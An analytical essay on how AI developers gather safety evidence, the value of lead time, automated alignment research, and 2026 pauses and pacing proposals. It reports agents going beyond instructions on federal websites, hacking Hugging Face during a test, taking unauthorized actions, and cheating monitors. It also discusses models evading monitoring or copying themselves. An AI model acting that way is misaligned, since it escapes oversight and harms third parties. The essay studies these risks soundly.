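- The same kind of failure would have happened again, so a repair was worth making.
- The design changed slowly enough for its record to remain useful.

More than a billion people use AI, so companies learn of common faults within days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a few testers had felt something was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good.

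A model can get a lot of use even if it is soon replaced. Suppose people send one model a billion requests a day. Three days without a particular failure would support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure happens at most once in a billion requests. All the world's airliners together would need 37 years to fly enough hours to support a similar claim. Replacing the model every three months therefore isn't a serious obstacle to gathering evidence about failures that occur at random and are easy to see.

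However, many failures are hard to see. A user can tell when a chatbot is flattering, but may not notice a security hole in the code it writes. Failures may also affect people who don't use the product. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in late September that it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

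Tests can miss a failure if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The opposite problem, a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, would be harder to catch, because even a million clean tests would be evidence only about its behavior in tests.

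Engineers repaired TCAS after 71 people died at Überlingen, but nobody could plan to learn that way from a failure that killed millions of people or put an AI system permanently beyond human control. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. By the failure-free formula, five years without one would support only a claim that the average rate is below 0.6 a year. Billions of harmless requests don't lower that limit much if the catastrophe depends on an opportunity that ordinary requests never provide.

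Some kinds of AI failure do recur. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their incidents of summer 2026 partly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Fixing the rewards could therefore prevent many incidents that look different. After another series of incidents, OpenAI stopped its staff from using a new model and turned the incidents into tests.

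But the next model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by December 1 Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra. In between, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. No amount of experience with a weaker model could have shown what Astra would do with that ability.

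### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually makes them safer. In 2019 it initially withheld its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI, so extreme caution seemed sensible. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Release also gives society time to adapt.

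In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly and industries where mistakes can kill people are cautious about new tools. People would then find many faults while the stakes were still small. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always rewards carelessness, and point out that the more cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise.

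Slow adoption protects against faults in hospitals or power stations, but not against harm that a model causes before release. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, so the hack didn't depend on any customer adopting them.

OpenAI itself accepts that gradual release has limits. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a critical capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI also says that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

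People who worry most about losing control of AI argue that a sufficiently capable model might disable its monitoring or copy itself to computers that its developers don't control. The developers could then no longer correct it, and might never get to apply what they learned from the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ability isn't the same as power, and that people can limit what a system has access to. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides, because the agents got past controls designed to contain them, but people regained control and investigated.

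It would be a mistake to choose one policy for every failure.

Developers can reasonably let users find frequent, mild faults, such as flattery, but they need other evidence about faults that could be catastrophic.

### Serial and parallel safety research

How soon developers could get that other evidence depends on how much of the research has to happen in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued that serial time was a key resource. He was answering researchers who defended work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it does even more to speed up alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

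Soares imagined that aligning a very advanced AI would take 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers could do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year blocks. The other 100 consisted of four problems that would each take 25 years, however many people worked on them. If advanced AI was 26 years away, a project that brought it two years closer would leave only 24 years for the 25-year problems. That would be fatal even if the project completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

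The arithmetic is right, but the 25 years is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Early research time may also be less useful than late research time. For example, researchers couldn't learn much about monitoring a model's written reasoning until models produced such reasoning. Hiring more people doesn't speed up a single line of thought, but an AI system might, if it reads and reasons faster than a person. That would shorten the serial part of the work. These are good reasons to doubt that the serial part takes decades, but they don't show that it takes only weeks.

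Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, approached the problem from the other end in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by asking what developers could do with different amounts of time:

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | Perhaps ten years |
| B | The US government, which helps American companies keep their lead | One to three years |
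| C | The leading company, acting alone | Its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small group of staff at a company that won't give up much of its lead | Very little |

Greenblatt thought the danger grew as a developer's lead time over rivals who would be less careful shrank. Lead time is most valuable just before a dangerous capability arrives, because researchers then have a nearly finished system to study and capable AI to help them.

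A company can't measure its lead precisely, because its rivals don't publish everything they have built. It could also lose the lead overnight if someone stole the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the idea that companies are in a single race toward a decisive system. If they are right, a few months' lead matters much less, and so does the danger that the lead is supposed to give the company time to address.

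### How much AI can speed up safety research

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work quickly comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores on safety tests and tried again. Other software checked the code and rejected methods that made the model less capable.

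The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of these failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. But cheap labor makes it possible to try that many methods. At the study's rate of $4 an hour, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the hardware for training. One researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

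In a separate experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent's best version of the model scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so little time, but the audit covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

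The results depended on short experiments. At half an hour each, five agents can finish 150 training runs in 15 hours. If each experiment required watching a model work for five days, the same agents would need 150 days. A company could buy enough machines to run all 150 experiments at once, but then none could build on the results of another. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability because capability work usually gets quicker feedback.

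The agents also need a test to improve against, and there is no test for a failure that nobody has discovered. Very rare failures present a similar problem, because most methods will score perfectly on a small test. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Some safety research can't be scored with a test, and mistakes in it are hard to spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The company would then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no agent had attempted sabotage. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

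AI can therefore already speed up the search for a repair once someone has defined the failure and built a good test for it. The steps that remain slow are finding the failure, training large models, watching them do long tasks, and having people check evidence they may not fully understand.

### What a lead buys

A simple example shows how these steps affect a schedule. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model sometimes evades monitoring. All the figures in this table are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic clear:

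| Work | Assumed time | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests, monitoring tools and computer defenses | 100 weeks with the original resources | Parallel |
| Finding the cause of the failure | 2 weeks | Serial |
| Retraining the model | 4 weeks | Serial |
| Watching the retrained model do long tasks | 4 weeks | Serial |
| Outside review and a decision | 2 weeks | Serial |

The developer has to build the tools once. It then needs 12 weeks for each attempt at a repair. If extra resources speed up the parallel work with no loss to coordination, the number of attempts it can finish is:

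| Resources | Three-month lead (13 weeks) | Two-year lead (104 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times | 0 | 7 |
| A hundred times | 1 | 8 |

Money greatly helps the developer with two years, which goes from no attempts to seven when it multiplies its resources by ten. The developer with three months gets only one attempt even if it spends a hundred times as much. If each attempt has an even chance of leaving no serious fault, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is more than 99 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and, more doubtfully, that the developer can recognize success.

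If AI then cut the search for the cause to two days and the review to one week, each attempt would take a little over nine weeks. The developer with three months and a hundred times the resources would still have time for only one. Halving the time for training and the trial as well would allow two attempts, but a shorter trial would reveal less about how the model behaves on long tasks.

Preparation would help more than a bigger budget. If the developer had built its tests and tools before discovering the failure, it could finish one attempt in three months with its original resources. It could also keep an older, safer model in service while it worked, if its customers would accept that.

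### What companies have done

Companies under competitive pressure have sometimes slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, in response to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It admitted that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays," and estimated that monitoring a model took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it.

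A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

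OpenAI paused again in late September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The company told the Associated Press in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

In two weeks, many engineers working at once can tighten network controls, which was much of what OpenAI wanted to do, but they cannot retrain a large model and watch it on long tasks. Keeping the largest run on hold after the August pause therefore probably helped alignment more than the pause itself did.

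OpenAI also started to borrow methods from older industries, such as the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases a long-term goal and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

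By November OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Its most advanced training ran without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time needed to notice and confirm a problem. Under the August procedure, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm.

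These reviews require a decision at the points where a mistake would do more harm, which is a clear improvement. But OpenAI both writes the safety documents and decides whether they are good enough. Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX showed how badly that arrangement can work when the company is in a hurry.

Even with the pauses, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about half a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its general index of capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Delays of a few weeks are evidence that companies can slow down while competing, but not that a company would accept a year's delay if the safety work needed one.

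### Proposals for a common pace

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, which may build the dangerous system anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier," a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international means of slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

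The companies have since discussed what a common limit might measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss figures and explained why loss wasn't enough.

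Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137. A developer could also change its loss figure by adjusting its training or the format of the test. A limit on loss might also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed for their incidents. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

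Companies could use better measures of capability to decide when to stop, but they also need to agree on when to start again. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to first check how well people can monitor a model. The proposal did not set the threshold or the test for passing it. If the test took a month of observation, every company would have to wait that month, so none would fall behind by doing it properly.

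Companies would also need a way to check that their rivals were complying. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

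Competition also limits the evidence that outside reviewers can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as airline passengers trust a regulator, but METR can't order Anthropic to stop.

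Only governments could give an outside body that power over every competitor. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help them coordinate. In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."
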